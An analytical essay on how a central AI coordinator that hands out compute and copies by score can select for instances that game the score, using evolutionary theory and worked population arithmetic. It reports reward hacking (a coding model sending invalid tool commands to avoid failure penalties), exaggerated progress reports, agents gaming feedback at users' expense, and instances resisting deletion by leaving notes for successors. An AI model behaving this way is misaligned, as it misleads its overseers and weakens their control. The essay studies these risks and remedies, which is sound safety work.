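# How central allocation of compute can select for AI instances that game the allocator

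## What the argument claims and the ideas it uses

In artificial selection, a breeder changes a population of plants or animals by choosing which ones reproduce. The same process can occur in software. If one AI system supervises many AI copies, and gives more processing power (compute) and more copies to those that appear to do the best work, the population gradually fills with their descendants. Those descendants inherit whatever traits earned the extra compute and copies, which may not be the traits that produce good work.

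Suppose a coordinator, the central AI that hands out compute and copies, runs 10,000 instances. An instance is one running copy of an AI with its own task, memory and instructions. One might design chips, another check proofs and another negotiate shipping contracts. Each week the coordinator estimates how much each instance got done and scores it accordingly. It shuts down the lower-scoring half and copies each remaining instance once, including its memory and instructions, so the total stays at 10,000. An instance and all its descendants form a lineage. Even if the scores were random, only about 800 of the original 10,000 lineages would still have running instances after twenty weeks.

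Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 instances have a habit of describing half-finished work as finished, and that the coordinator usually misses it. Suppose also that each of them leaves, on average, 1.2 descendants the next week for every one left by an equally useful instance without the habit. The ratio of exaggerators to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each week. The two groups are about equal after 25 weeks, and after about 50 the exaggerators outnumber the rest 99 to 1. This happens even though nobody told any instance to exaggerate and the coordinator wanted accurate reports. The figures are invented, and they assume that every copy keeps the habit and that the coordinator never notices the pattern.

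### The argument in steps

1. Instances differ in ways that affect their scores.
2. Copies inherit some of those differences.
3. The coordinator gives more copies and more compute to instances with higher scores.
4. The score is an imperfect measure of usefulness, meaning what an instance contributes to the coordinator's real goals. Some traits therefore raise the score without adding usefulness.
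5. So traits that raise the score become more common, including traits that add nothing useful.

Raising the score by means that do not add usefulness is gaming, whether or not the instance intends it.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because useful traits also raise the score and so spread too. The average instance could become more useful for years even as gaming spreads. The more alarming conclusion, that gaming crowds out real work, needs another premise: that gaming raises the score with less compute or time than real work does, or that it interferes with real work. That premise is plausible for an instance with a fixed compute budget and a week to impress the coordinator, but it does not follow from the five steps.

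### Three conditions for evolution by selection

The argument's first three steps restate principles from evolutionary biology without reference to organisms. In *The Units of Selection*, Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin noted that these principles do not depend on a particular mechanism of inheritance, such as genes, or on competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster. Likewise, a coordinator with more than enough compute for everyone would still be selecting if it copied some lineages faster than others.

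The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, found the 1970 wording too strict because fitness does not have to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring this generation, and height is heritable, then the next generation is taller, even if height no longer brings an advantage. For the coordinator, fitness is the expected number of copies, or the share of compute, that a type of instance gets in the next round. A trick that exploited a flaw in the scoring for a single month can still affect the makeup of the population long after the coordinator has fixed the flaw.

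Godfrey-Smith also required little for inheritance, only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population. But on his account, selection in the full sense also needs reproduction, so killing off the weak is not enough. The coordinator could therefore avoid full selection by shutting down low scorers and refilling their places from one clean original. Exaggerators would make up a larger share of the survivors than before, but they would not be copied.

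In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) applied the three conditions directly to AI, calling them variation, retention and differential fitness. Developers have good reasons to want variation, since a mixed group of systems can specialize and tends to make better decisions than a single system. Retention can come from copying, imitation, or the reuse of training data and designs. Hendrycks concludes from these conditions that selection will act on AI populations and that the only open question is how strongly. That seems right for the coordinator's population. Once the coordinator copies high scorers with their memories intact, some selection is unavoidable, and the dispute is about its strength and direction.

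### Natural and artificial selection

Selection can be gamed only if it has a purpose. Artificial selection has a chooser whose purpose the results can fail to serve. Natural selection has no chooser or goal, so the capture of a slow hare can't serve a goal well or badly.

Darwin wrote in *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection* that man "can act only on external and visible characters," while natural selection can act on every internal organ. The coordinator may see far more of an instance than a farmer sees of a cow, but it still has to act on something it can observe, such as reports, test results, logs or the opinions of other instances. Darwin also wrote that selection by man can be unconscious as well as methodical. An owner who simply breeds from his best pointers changes the breed over the years without meaning to. A coordinator that is only trying to put compute where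 it does the most good can change the population of instances in the same way.

Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure becomes a worse guide to a goal once someone uses it to select or reward. The coordinator's score may track usefulness well among the first 10,000 instances but badly among their descendants, because each round of copying also favors instances whose scores overstate their usefulness.

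The importance of the distinction between natural and artificial selection depends on the question. Godfrey-Smith gives it no theoretical importance within biology, since the same conditions produce change in both cases. Hendrycks sets it aside on the grounds that competition with rivals mostly determines which AIs companies pick, even when the choice looks free. That is a fair description of an AI industry, but it would not apply to a coordinator with no rivals.

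### Why a singleton might be expected to end the competition

A company could run its data center by the Sunday rule, and developers already put teams of agents under a lead agent. The argument is more surprising when the coordinator runs everything. Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its rule, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain. A world government or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

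In an earlier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that only a singleton could keep evolution under control. He imagined a population of uploads, human minds running on computers. An upload's copies need no childhood, so the population could double in days or less. Some uploads give up leisure, or hand parts of their thinking to specialized modules until perhaps nobody conscious is left. They work more cheaply and come to outnumber the rest. A state could tax these uploads and subsidize the others, but this would reduce its output, and states without such a policy would overtake it. Selection would then have moved from individuals to states. Only a singleton could accept the lost output indefinitely, because it has no competitors.

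The singleton in this account ends competition between powers at the top, but selection continues beneath it because there is still a varied population and rules about who multiplies. Bostrom has the singleton change the fitness function for its "internal ecology of agents," for instance through separate tax codes for desirable and undesirable types and a ban on the most dangerous ones. He rejects the alternative of preventing unwanted variants from ever arising. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but growth, learning and new combinations of modules would still produce unexpected characters, and stopping those would require a frozen society. In the later note he adds that a superintelligent singleton might run evolutionary algorithms inside itself to increase its diversity.

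### How the competition moves inside

Bostrom treats the singleton's internal population as something it can steer, rather than concluding that competition moves inside the singleton. The disagreement is over how well the singleton can steer, which depends on measurement. Separate tax codes work only if the collector can tell the two types of taxpayer apart, and instances that game the score are exactly the ones the coordinator misclassifies.

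Bostrom's paper contains material for a reply. In discussing why showy displays might lose their point in an advanced society, he suggests that auditors could verify a claimed quality by inspecting the mind in question. If a coordinator could inspect usefulness that way, and had the resources to do so for all 10,000 instances, step 4 would fail, and so would the argument. But this would be difficult. Inspection might reveal an instance's honesty or effort, but mostly not the worth of its chip design or line of research, because that depends on what happens afterwards in the world.

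In biology, selection within a larger unit can harm that unit. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mold *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal hereditary particle displaces the normal one within the cell. Cells left with only the abnormal particle die, so selection among molds limits the spread of a particle that would otherwise take over. In a roughly similar way, a firm or state that gives its resources to the wrong people tends to lose ground to others. Bostrom notes that rivals may overtake a stagnating state, whereas nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it in this way.

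Together, these points suggest that a singleton is vulnerable to bad internal selection in a way the mold is not, because it has no rivals to outcompete it when that selection goes wrong. But a singleton can notice the problem and rewrite its allocation rule. Without rivals, it can also choose a safer rule that wastes some compute. How much the lack of rivals matters depends on whether the coordinator uses this freedom.

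Hendrycks's general worry applies only partly to this setting, because his main argument depends on rivalry. Corporations and militaries adopt whichever AIs help them win, and the AIs that spread will tend to be selfish, by which he means that they behave so as to propagate their own information at the expense of others. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this competition and thwart natural selection. A singleton would be coordination of that kind, so it would remove the main driver of selection in his account.

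Hendrycks also argues that deliberate selection has limits even without competitors, because a chooser rewards whatever passes the test. He lists being useful and "only appearing useful" as separate traits likely to help an AI spread. In one of his examples, researchers trained an AI agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled, hitting the same three targets, crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it outscored agents that sailed the course properly. He adds that an AI that passes a goal to other AIs may not get it carried out, since those sub-agents can have their own aims, including self-preservation. These points don't depend on a market, but they also don't show that gaming would win under a coordinator that watches for it, since the boat agent's trick was obvious to anyone who looked at the screen.

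### Gaming without intent and gaming on purpose

Two claims are easy to confuse. The first is that selection favors gaming even if no instance intends it. The second is that a clever instance will figure out the coordinator's scoring method and deliberately game it.

Hendrycks illustrates unintended gaming with the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats it and the fluke gets into its next host. This behavior evolved without any plan by the fluke, because ancestors that happened to affect ants this way left more descendants. An AI instance can likewise exaggerate without lying. If it sincerely overrates its own work, it gains the same advantage as one that lies, and possibly a larger one, since a coordinator checking for lies would find none. Hendrycks cites the biologist Robert Trivers for the idea that people deceive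 themselves to deceive others better, and a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

Deliberate gaming looks more like Volkswagen's emissions software, another of Hendrycks's examples, which changed how the engine ran during official tests. The company knew what the test was and designed its cars to pass. An AI instance could game the allocator in its first week if it understood the scoring and had a reason to care about the result. This wouldn't require copying, inheritance or repeated rounds.

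The difference affects which remedies work. Wiping memories between rounds, or copying high scorers less eagerly, weakens selection and so slows unintended gaming, but it does little against an instance that can work out the trick again each round. The evidence should also differ. If gaming appears at full strength before the coordinator has copied anything, it must come from the instances' reasoning or their original training. A rise from rare to common over many rounds, concentrated in particular lineages, is evidence of selection.

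In practice the two would probably reinforce each other. Godfrey-Smith notes that selection can act on variation that isn't random, though it then explains less of the outcome. An instance can invent a trick on purpose, and its copies can then repeat the trick out of habit. Selection can also spread the motive behind such tricks. Hendrycks expects that AIs able to edit their own values would come under pressure to value their own propagation directly. A milder form of this motive is fitness-seeking, which means wanting the things that get an instance selected, such as high scores or further copies. A fitness-seeking instance does honest work whenever that is the easiest way to get a high score. While that holds, the coordinator would have no reason, based on the instance's record, to treat it differently from one that cares about the work.

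## What can differ between copies of an AI and be passed on

The most serious objection to the argument is that if the coordinator fills its data centers by copying one AI 10,000 times, selection may seem to have no differences to act on. Scoring and copying cannot favor a trait that every instance shares equally, so choosing the best of 10,000 identical copies just produces the same AI again.

Identical instances would still get different scores. *AgentLens* (2026), a coding benchmark, ran the same agent with the same settings five times on each of 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time, but its result on the other 16 changed from run to run. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) collected more than 18,000 runs of AI agents on four scientific tasks, varying factors such as model size, time limit and the information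 supplied. About 54% of the variation in scores was between runs of the same setup. A coordinator that copied the winners among identical instances would be rewarding luck. Some lineages would multiply and others would die out, but the population would behave as before.

The objection holds at the moment of copying but weakens once the instances start work, because they get different tasks, keep different notes and may receive different training. The question is how many of these differences the next copy inherits.

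### Five channels of inheritance

A copy of an AI can inherit what the original learned that morning, whereas children don't inherit the muscles their parents built at the gym. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) lists model weights, code, instructions and working state among the things an AI's successors can inherit. Five channels of inheritance matter for the coordinator's population.

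| Channel | How differences arise | What a copy receives | Can the coordinator read it? | Can the coordinator erase it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned | Further training on one lineage's work | An exact copy | Hardly, so it mostly has to test behavior | Yes, by reloading old weights and losing the training |
| Memory | The instance saves notes about past tasks | An exact copy, which the new instance then adds to and rewrites | Yes, but the effect of a note is hard to predict | Yes, if it finds every file |
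| System prompt, the standing instructions | The coordinator or the instance edits the text | An exact copy | Yes, easily | Yes, easily |
| Saved skills and tools | The instance writes or downloads programs | An exact copy, or access to a shared library | Yes, but flaws are easy to miss | Yes, but work that depends on them may break |
| Designed successors | The instance builds its own replacement | Whatever the designer passes on | It depends on what the designer changed | Yes, by returning to an earlier version |

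Training put an unwanted habit into the weights of Composer, a model made by the coding company Cursor. Cursor trains Composer on how real users respond to it, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours. The training process originally discarded examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid commands as failures.

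Any copy of the affected weights would have carried the habit. But Cursor was improving a single model, so the habit mainly distinguished successive versions, not running instances. A coordinator would need to train its lineages separately to create differences for selection to act on. That could happen if each agent kept learning after deployment, an approach that *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) investigates.

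Differences in weights are the hardest to check. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond to the view that today's AI is domesticated and not yet a Darwinian threat. They point out that even a human breeder of complex AI would have to judge it by its behavior. Behavioral tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Memory can change an AI's behavior without any training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent worked through a set of software problems for three rounds and saved summaries of the strategies it had used. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% when given the summaries, although its weights had not changed.

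The same researchers gave agents notes on past cases and the feedback each case had received. In one example, a customer service agent whose notes linked refunds to good ratings offered refunds that nobody had asked for. More than 60% of the time, leading models did what had earned good feedback before, at the expense of the user or the business. The researchers wrote these notes by hand, but they saw similar results in simulated conversations. They didn't copy the agents, but an instance that started with the same notes would have the same habit from the start.

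Some system prompts affect agents much more than others. The information that Wiedmann and colleagues gave their agents affected scores more than the time limit or model size did. But asking agents to check their own answers barely changed how much they checked, while giving them a dedicated checking tool changed it substantially. An inherited instruction to report honestly might therefore affect reports less than an inherited program that writes them.

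Tools can also carry faults that nobody chose. Shao and colleagues found that agents built and reused tools with potential security flaws in more than 76% of cases. If all lineages draw on the same library, a bad tool can reach the whole population without selection, and it would then give no lineage an advantage over another.

Designed successors are the least like copies. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, AI agents rewrite their own code, test the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this kind of evolution and two others. If inherited behavior is fixed, a population can only spread what some members already do, which takes very long if those members are rare. The population adapts faster if members pass on what they learn, and faster still if they also generate several variants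 of themselves and keep the best, provided that they learn well enough.

When the agents in the model judge their variants against the wrong target, generating more variants only gets them to the wrong behavior sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct this, because reproduction in the model depends on what works. In the coordinator's population, reproduction depends on the score, so selection can correct the error only to the extent that the score reflects what works.

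### How much of a high score copies inherit

The heritability of the score is the share of its variation that copies inherit. Suppose the average score is 50 and the top half of instances average 58. If 90% of the variation comes from luck in the tasks they were given, heritability is 10%, so copies of the top half would keep a tenth of the eight-point lead and average 50.8 on new tasks. If copies inherited nothing, they would average 50. *Early usage and meaning of evolvability* recounts a similar case in a thought experiment by Braterman about clays whose structure is copied with varying accuracy. If accuracy is zero, the offspring of the selected clays vary as widely as the original population did, so the gain from selection disappears.

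Luck affects an agent's score because some tasks are harder than others and because the agent performs inconsistently on the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates these two sources statistically. A copy that gets a new task inherits neither kind of luck. But if copies continue their parent's easy assignment, high scores will persist in the lineage, and the coordinator may wrongly attribute them to ability.

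Going by the 54% figure, up to 46% of the variation could be heritable if copies inherited their whole setup. That is probably far too high for the coordinator's population, because Wiedmann and colleagues deliberately made their setups very different. Instances descended from one AI would differ less, so luck would account for more of the variation.

Low heritability slows selection less than one might expect. When the coordinator copies the top half each week, each exaggerator needs only a 60% chance of reaching the top half, instead of 50%, to have the 1.2-fold advantage in the earlier example. If scores follow a bell curve with the averages above, exaggerating has to add only about 2.5 points for that. The habit would never account for more than about 2% of the variation in scores, but it would take over the population as quickly as in that example.

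### Yudkowsky's conditions

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) argues that replication and competition are not enough for evolution. The essay relies on Price's equation. In its simplest form, the average of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which measures how far the two vary together. This covariance is zero among identical copies, which is the identical-copies objection in mathematical form. Cadotte uses a fuller version with a second term for changes that occur in transmission, such as a copy losing its parent's habit. If every copy keeps the habit and no other instance picks it up, the second term is zero, and the first term raises the exaggerators' share from 1% to just under 1.2% in one week.

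Yudkowsky sets demanding conditions for cumulative selection. Entities must replicate, and they must differ substantially in both their traits and how much they reproduce, with a lasting link between the two. They must also inherit traits accurately over many generations, and new individuals must frequently replace a large part of the population. Corporations don't meet these conditions. A spin-off only loosely resembles its parent, partly because a chief executive can't be duplicated. If the resemblance fades after four generations, selection can build on only four generations of results.

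Tiny self-copying machines could fail to evolve because they copy their instructions too accurately. Their designers could encrypt the building instructions so that a single error would scramble them completely. Each machine would pass on the original instructions, so its own defects would not reach its grandchildren.

The coordinator's population comes closer to meeting the list than either of these. Digital files copy almost perfectly, and replacing half the population every week gives 52 rounds a year. The coordinator could protect the weights and system prompt as the designers would protect the machines' instructions. It would still have to deal with memory and tools, which resemble what Yudkowsky calls prions, errors that reproduce themselves outside the instructions. Yudkowsky gives prions little weight because they would hardly affect how fast a machine reproduces. In his example,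 a helpful prion cuts the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. Notes can change an AI's behavior far more than that, as the fall in refusals shows, but nobody has measured how much they would change the number of times an instance is copied.

The list is also stricter than the argument about gaming requires, because it gives the conditions for complex adaptations, which take many steps to build. A reader commented under the essay that a single mutation can do great damage if it disables the switch that stops a machine from replicating. Exaggerating progress is just as simple. Even a complicated trick wouldn't need to evolve step by step if an instance invented it whole. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the complex features of corporations come mainly from human design.

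### Restoring copies from a vetted original

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a way to keep copies from drifting apart. The paper concerns emulations, the software versions of human minds that Bostrom called uploads, but Shulman also made the case for intelligent software in general, according to a 2010 Oxford Martin School seminar announcement. An organization saves an emulation in a known state and tests copies of it exhaustively, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. It then runs many copies for a short time, deletes them and starts again from the saved state. The copies accept deletion because they care more about the group's shared aims than about their own survival. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism.

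Cadotte describes how many animals set aside the cells that can contribute to offspring, so a mutation in a skin cell can multiply in the body but can't reach the next generation. Similarly, if the coordinator made new instances only from a protected original, changes in working instances wouldn't be passed on to new ones.

Full restoration would reset the weights, memory, prompt and private tools together, but if the original exaggerates, every copy will too. Restoration would also miss anything stored elsewhere, such as a shared tool library, advice left in a project file or a successor running under another name. Cadotte therefore distinguishes limiting how much a lineage multiplies from closing every route by which its traits could be passed on. An instance's willingness to be deleted also matters, because one that wanted to persist would have a reason to leave notes for its replacement.

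The main drawback of restoring instances from the original is that they lose what they have learned. Suppose a chip designer needs two days to learn a project. Restoring it every week would waste more than a quarter of its compute, while restoring it every four weeks would waste about 7%. In those four weeks, a habit with a 1.2-fold weekly advantage could at most roughly double its share. If the coordinator instead used the original only to replace low scorers, the survivors would keep what they had learned. An exaggerator would have only a 60% chance of surviving each week, so the habit would shrink unless other instances kept picking it up.

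Shulman would reduce this drawback by taking new snapshots after a copy has learned something useful. He also proposes training thousands or millions of copies in different ways and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. This is again artificial selection, and it is very strong. If the template came from a single winner, a habit found in one instance in a million could spread to the whole population in one round. But the coordinator would then have only one candidate to inspect, so it could inspect it far more thoroughly than it could inspect 10,000.

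In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that relying on one version could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also expected that finding and removing differences in values would be expensive. The coordinator would probably need to keep separate originals for chip design, proof checking and negotiation, and vet each one whenever it is updated.

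### When inheritance is strong enough to matter

In the exaggeration example, an exaggerator has a 60% chance each week of surviving and gaining one copy. If a fraction *f* of copies keep the habit, each exaggerator leaves an average of 0.6 × (1 + *f*) exaggerators the following week. The habit spreads when that number is above one, so more than two-thirds of copies must keep it. If exaggerating gave only a 52% chance of reaching the top half, more than 92% of copies would have to keep it. Even with perfect copying, exaggerators would then need over two years to go from 1% of the population to half.

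Copied memory files, private tools and separately trained weights could all easily exceed the two-thirds mark. A system prompt that only the coordinator can edit would not carry an instance's own tricks, and designed successors could fall above or below the mark. The calculation leaves out instances that start gaming the allocator on their own, which would keep the habit going even when copies rarely inherit it.

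*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable criteria for when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls on heredity. As one such measure, the coordinator could randomly assign fresh tasks to high scorers and their new copies. If the copies do no better than the rest of the population, the high scores were luck. If they keep part of the lead, they have inherited something, though the test doesn't show whether it is skill or gaming.

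## How a rule for sharing compute acts as a fitness function

The coordinator's allocation rule converts scores into numbers of copies, so it determines the fitness of each type of instance. When shares are proportional to scores, simple algebra is enough to track the population from round to round.

### The share equation

Suppose the coordinator has 10,000 places to fill each round and divides them in proportion to the scores of the current 10,000 instances. An instance with an average score gets one place, and an instance 10% above the average gets 1.1 places, with extra compute standing in for a fraction of a copy. Adding up all the instances of one type gives

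next share = current share × score ÷ mean score.

*The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) gives the same formula for biological populations, with fitness in place of the score, so the score is the fitness under this rule. Under any other rule, the number of places the rule assigns to a score replaces the score in the formula.

Suppose some instances are honest and others game the score. Honest instances have a usefulness and a score of 1.00. Gaming instances put some of their effort into looking good, which lowers their usefulness to 0.90 but raises their score to 1.10. If 100 of the 10,000 instances are gaming, the scores add up to 9,900 + 110 = 10,010, and the gaming instances get just under 110 places in the next round.

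The formula divides both types' shares by the same mean score, so the ratio of gamers to honest instances grows by a factor of exactly 1.10 each round. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, and 1.10^48 is about 97, so gamers make up half the population after about 48 rounds. More generally, the number of rounds is the logarithm of the starting disadvantage (here 99) divided by the logarithm of the advantage (here 1.10). Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, prove a lower bound of the same form on the average time a fitter type takes to overtake its rival when AI lineages suffer random shocks, such as a failure of shared hardware.

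Because of the logarithm, being rare delays gamers only modestly. A single gamer among 10,000 instances would need about 97 rounds to reach half, only twice as long as a hundred gamers would. But the formula describes averages, and a single lineage can die out by chance. If the number of copies followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.1, a lone gamer's lineage would die out about 82% of the time. With a hundred gamers at the start, the chance that all their lineages die out is negligible.

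### Why the mean score rises while usefulness falls

After the allocation, each instance counts in proportion to its score. The new mean usefulness is therefore the average of score × usefulness, divided by the mean score. Subtracting the old mean usefulness leaves the selection term of the Price equation:

change in mean usefulness = covariance of score and usefulness ÷ mean score.

The covariance is the average, over all instances, of two differences multiplied together: the instance's score minus the mean score, and its usefulness minus the mean usefulness. If higher-scoring instances tend to be more useful, the covariance is positive and the allocation raises mean usefulness, but if they tend to be less useful, the allocation lowers it. Because the equation divides the covariance by the mean score, doubling every score would change nothing. The transmission term is again zero, because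 every copy keeps its parent's type.

In the first round, gamers score 0.099 above the mean, and their usefulness is 0.099 below the mean usefulness. They are so few that the covariance between score and usefulness is only about −0.0001, and the total usefulness of the 10,000 instances falls from 9,990 to 9,989. Once gamers make up half the population, the total falls by about 24 per round.

Putting the score in the place of usefulness gives a different result. The covariance of the score with itself is its variance, which can't be negative, so the mean score never falls. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives this as a version of the biologist Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem that mean fitness rises when offspring inherit their parents' type exactly. The two averages in the example move in opposite directions:

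| Round | Gamers' share | Mean score | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.001 | 0.999 |
| 24 | 9% | 1.009 | 0.991 |
| 48 | 49% | 1.049 | 0.951 |
| 72 | 91% | 1.091 | 0.909 |
| 96 | 99% | 1.099 | 0.901 |

A coordinator that used only its own scores would record an improvement of almost 10% in the population, even though the population's useful work had fallen by almost 10%.

The Price equation covers one round at a time. As *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out, predicting later rounds takes the whole distribution of types, not just the means. So a coordinator that tests its scoring once and finds that high scorers are more useful can't assume this will last. Suppose that 10% of the original population are skilled, honest instances whose usefulness and score are both 1.08, 1% are gamers as before, and the rest are ordinary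 honest instances. At first the covariance between score and usefulness is positive. Mean usefulness rises from 1.007 to about 1.038 over 49 rounds, as skilled instances replace ordinary ones. By then gamers make up 17% of the population, and they begin to displace the skilled instances. After 105 rounds mean usefulness has fallen below its starting level, and it continues down toward 0.90. If a round lasts a week, mean usefulness rises for almost a year before it starts to decline.

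A positive covariance doesn't show that instances scored well because they were useful, either. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes that a trait may cause high fitness, result from it, or share a cause with it. An instance that receives more compute because of its score may do better work as a result. The coordinator would then find that its high scorers are useful even if it had picked them badly.

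### How steeply the rule rewards a score

A coordinator might want a steeper rule so that its best instances get most of the compute quickly. Suppose it allocates places in proportion to the fifth power of the score. A gamer's fitness is then 1.10 to the fifth power, or about 1.61, compared with 1.00 for an honest instance. Gamers reach half the population in about 10 rounds instead of 48.

Raising scores to a positive power changes how fast the population moves but not where it ends up, because the type with the highest score still wins. In the example with skilled instances, using the fifth power would make usefulness peak sooner, after about 10 rounds, and drop below its starting level sooner, after about 21. A power of zero gives every instance the same allocation, so neither gaming nor skill earns an instance more compute.

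A rule based on rank can be much steeper than it looks. Suppose the coordinator copies the top half of instances, as in the weekly example at the beginning, but scores contain no luck. Every gamer would be in the top half, so the number of gamers would double each round, from 100 to 6,400 in six rounds. The same would happen if their scores were 1.001 instead of 1.10. Luck in the scores would weaken this effect.

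Penalties can change which type of AI instance outcompetes the others. In Lo and Zhao's model, humans give an instance fewer copies if they judge that it serves only its own replication. An instance can serve humans honestly or fake it. In their example, honest service reduces its growth by 10% and faking reduces it by 15%. The evaluators misjudge honest instances 10% of the time but never detect faking.

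With a penalty of 30% of an instance's copies, honest instances grow faster than fakers. Their growth factors are 0.873 and 0.850 respectively, relative to an unpenalized instance that spends everything on its own replication. A 90% penalty lowers the honest factor to 0.819 but leaves the fakers' factor unchanged, because the evaluators judge some honest instances, but no fakers, to be self-serving. In this example, honest instances grow faster than fakers only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

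That upper limit depends on fakers passing the evaluation more reliably than honest instances do. If the evaluators also caught fakers 10% of the time, honest instances would win at every penalty above 12%. It isn't obvious which assumption fits a coordinator better. An instance that only prepares for the evaluation may well pass it more often than one that is busy with the work.

### Programs that design their successors

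The two-type example assumes that instances only copy themselves. Harris's model covers AIs that design their successors, which may have little in common with the programs that made them. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, so biologists often picture a population moving over a landscape of possible genomes. Harris replaces the landscape with an infinite tree. Each point is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with its own probability. A lineage can move outward but never return to an earlier program.

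Fitness in the model is the amount of compute that humans allocate to a program's descendants. Humans choose the fitness function, but they can't choose which successors a program designs. In each generation, programs gain or lose share according to their fitness, as in the share equation, and then their successors replace them.

Fitness can fall under these assumptions. If every program designs exactly one successor and each is worse than the last, the whole population gets worse, because there is nothing better to select. The long-run winner is the program with the highest *lineage exponent*, the average factor (a geometric mean, since growth compounds) by which its whole line of descendants grows per generation. For example, a program with a fitness of 1.10 whose descendants all have a fitness of 0.95 gets ahead of a rival whose line stays at 1.00, but it loses the lead within three generations.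 A trick that raises one instance's score therefore matters little in the long run unless its successors keep it or find a better one.

Harris then assumes that every program has at least some fixed probability of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only produces further copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's mean fitness converges to the highest level that any program in the tree can reach or approach. Roughly, each time the search finds a fitter program, that program leaves behind locked copies that can't deteriorate, and the fittest locked copies eventually outgrow everything else.

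A coordinator's population could come close to this if the coordinator saved snapshots of its high scorers and kept running them. The snapshots would preserve an instance that was good at fooling the coordinator as reliably as one that was good at designing chips.

Harris also proves that this convergence brings mean usefulness to its value at the top fitness level, provided that the expected usefulness of programs at each level is bounded and changes continuously with fitness. So a score can track usefulness well across most of the population and still lead to a bad result if the very highest-scoring programs are less useful. The bound excludes catastrophes of unlimited size. Without it, even a tiny share of dangerous programs could outweigh the benefits of all the others.

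### When usefulness and deception both raise fitness

Harris applies the theorem to a case where fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the evaluators. Both parts then rise to their maximum, because if either stayed below it, total fitness would also stay below its maximum, which the theorem rules out.

This result requires that a single program can reach both maxima. Harris ensures this by assuming that programs inherit capability and deception independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as any other to design a capable successor. In the two-type example, honest instances have a usefulness of 1.00 and gain nothing from deception, while gamers have a usefulness of 0.90 and gain 0.20 from it. Under Harris's assumption, the population can also produce an instance with a usefulness of 1.00 that gains the full 0.20, for a score of 1.20. If this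 type started as 1% of a population of gamers, it would make up half the population in about 53 rounds, and mean usefulness would eventually recover to 1.00. The theorem therefore predicts more deception but not less useful work.

Usefulness falls permanently only if deception uses up something the work needs, such as compute or time. Gamers in the example give up 0.10 of usefulness to gain 0.20 from deception. If instances could keep trading at that rate, the highest-scoring one would do no useful work and score 2.00. More realistically, deception would bring diminishing returns, and selection would favor shifting effort toward it until a little more effort spent on deception raised the score no more than the same effort spent on real work. The model can't determine how much usefulness would be left at that point, because that depends on how easily the coordinator can be fooled.

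The model also leaves out strategy. Programs don't communicate, form coalitions or change their designs in response to each other, and the humans don't respond to the programs. Each program's fitness is fixed forever. If a coordinator noticed a trick and changed its scoring, fitness would change and the convergence result would no longer apply. The theorem also describes only the limit after unlimited time, not how quickly programs approach it, so the coordinator might have years to make such changes.

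Some systems already change the rule as they run. In most systems that evolve programs with AI, the mechanism that allocates compute stays fixed while the programs change, according to *EvoAlloc* (2026). *EvoAlloc* introduces a system that also evolves this mechanism, using experience from earlier searches. A changing rule could stop old tricks from working, but it could also allow new ones if whatever guides its evolution is easy to game.

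### Whether an AI judge would make a difference

Harris's argument is about deception of human evaluators. He expects automated criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, to select less for deception. The coordinator is an AI, which might seem to remove the problem.

The proof doesn't require a human judge, though. Harris says that the theory doesn't specify what determines fitness, and the proof requires only that programs can raise some part of their fitness by deception. An AI that reads progress reports and decides which ones to believe is exercising judgment much as a person would, and automating that judgment doesn't make it a test with a definite right answer.

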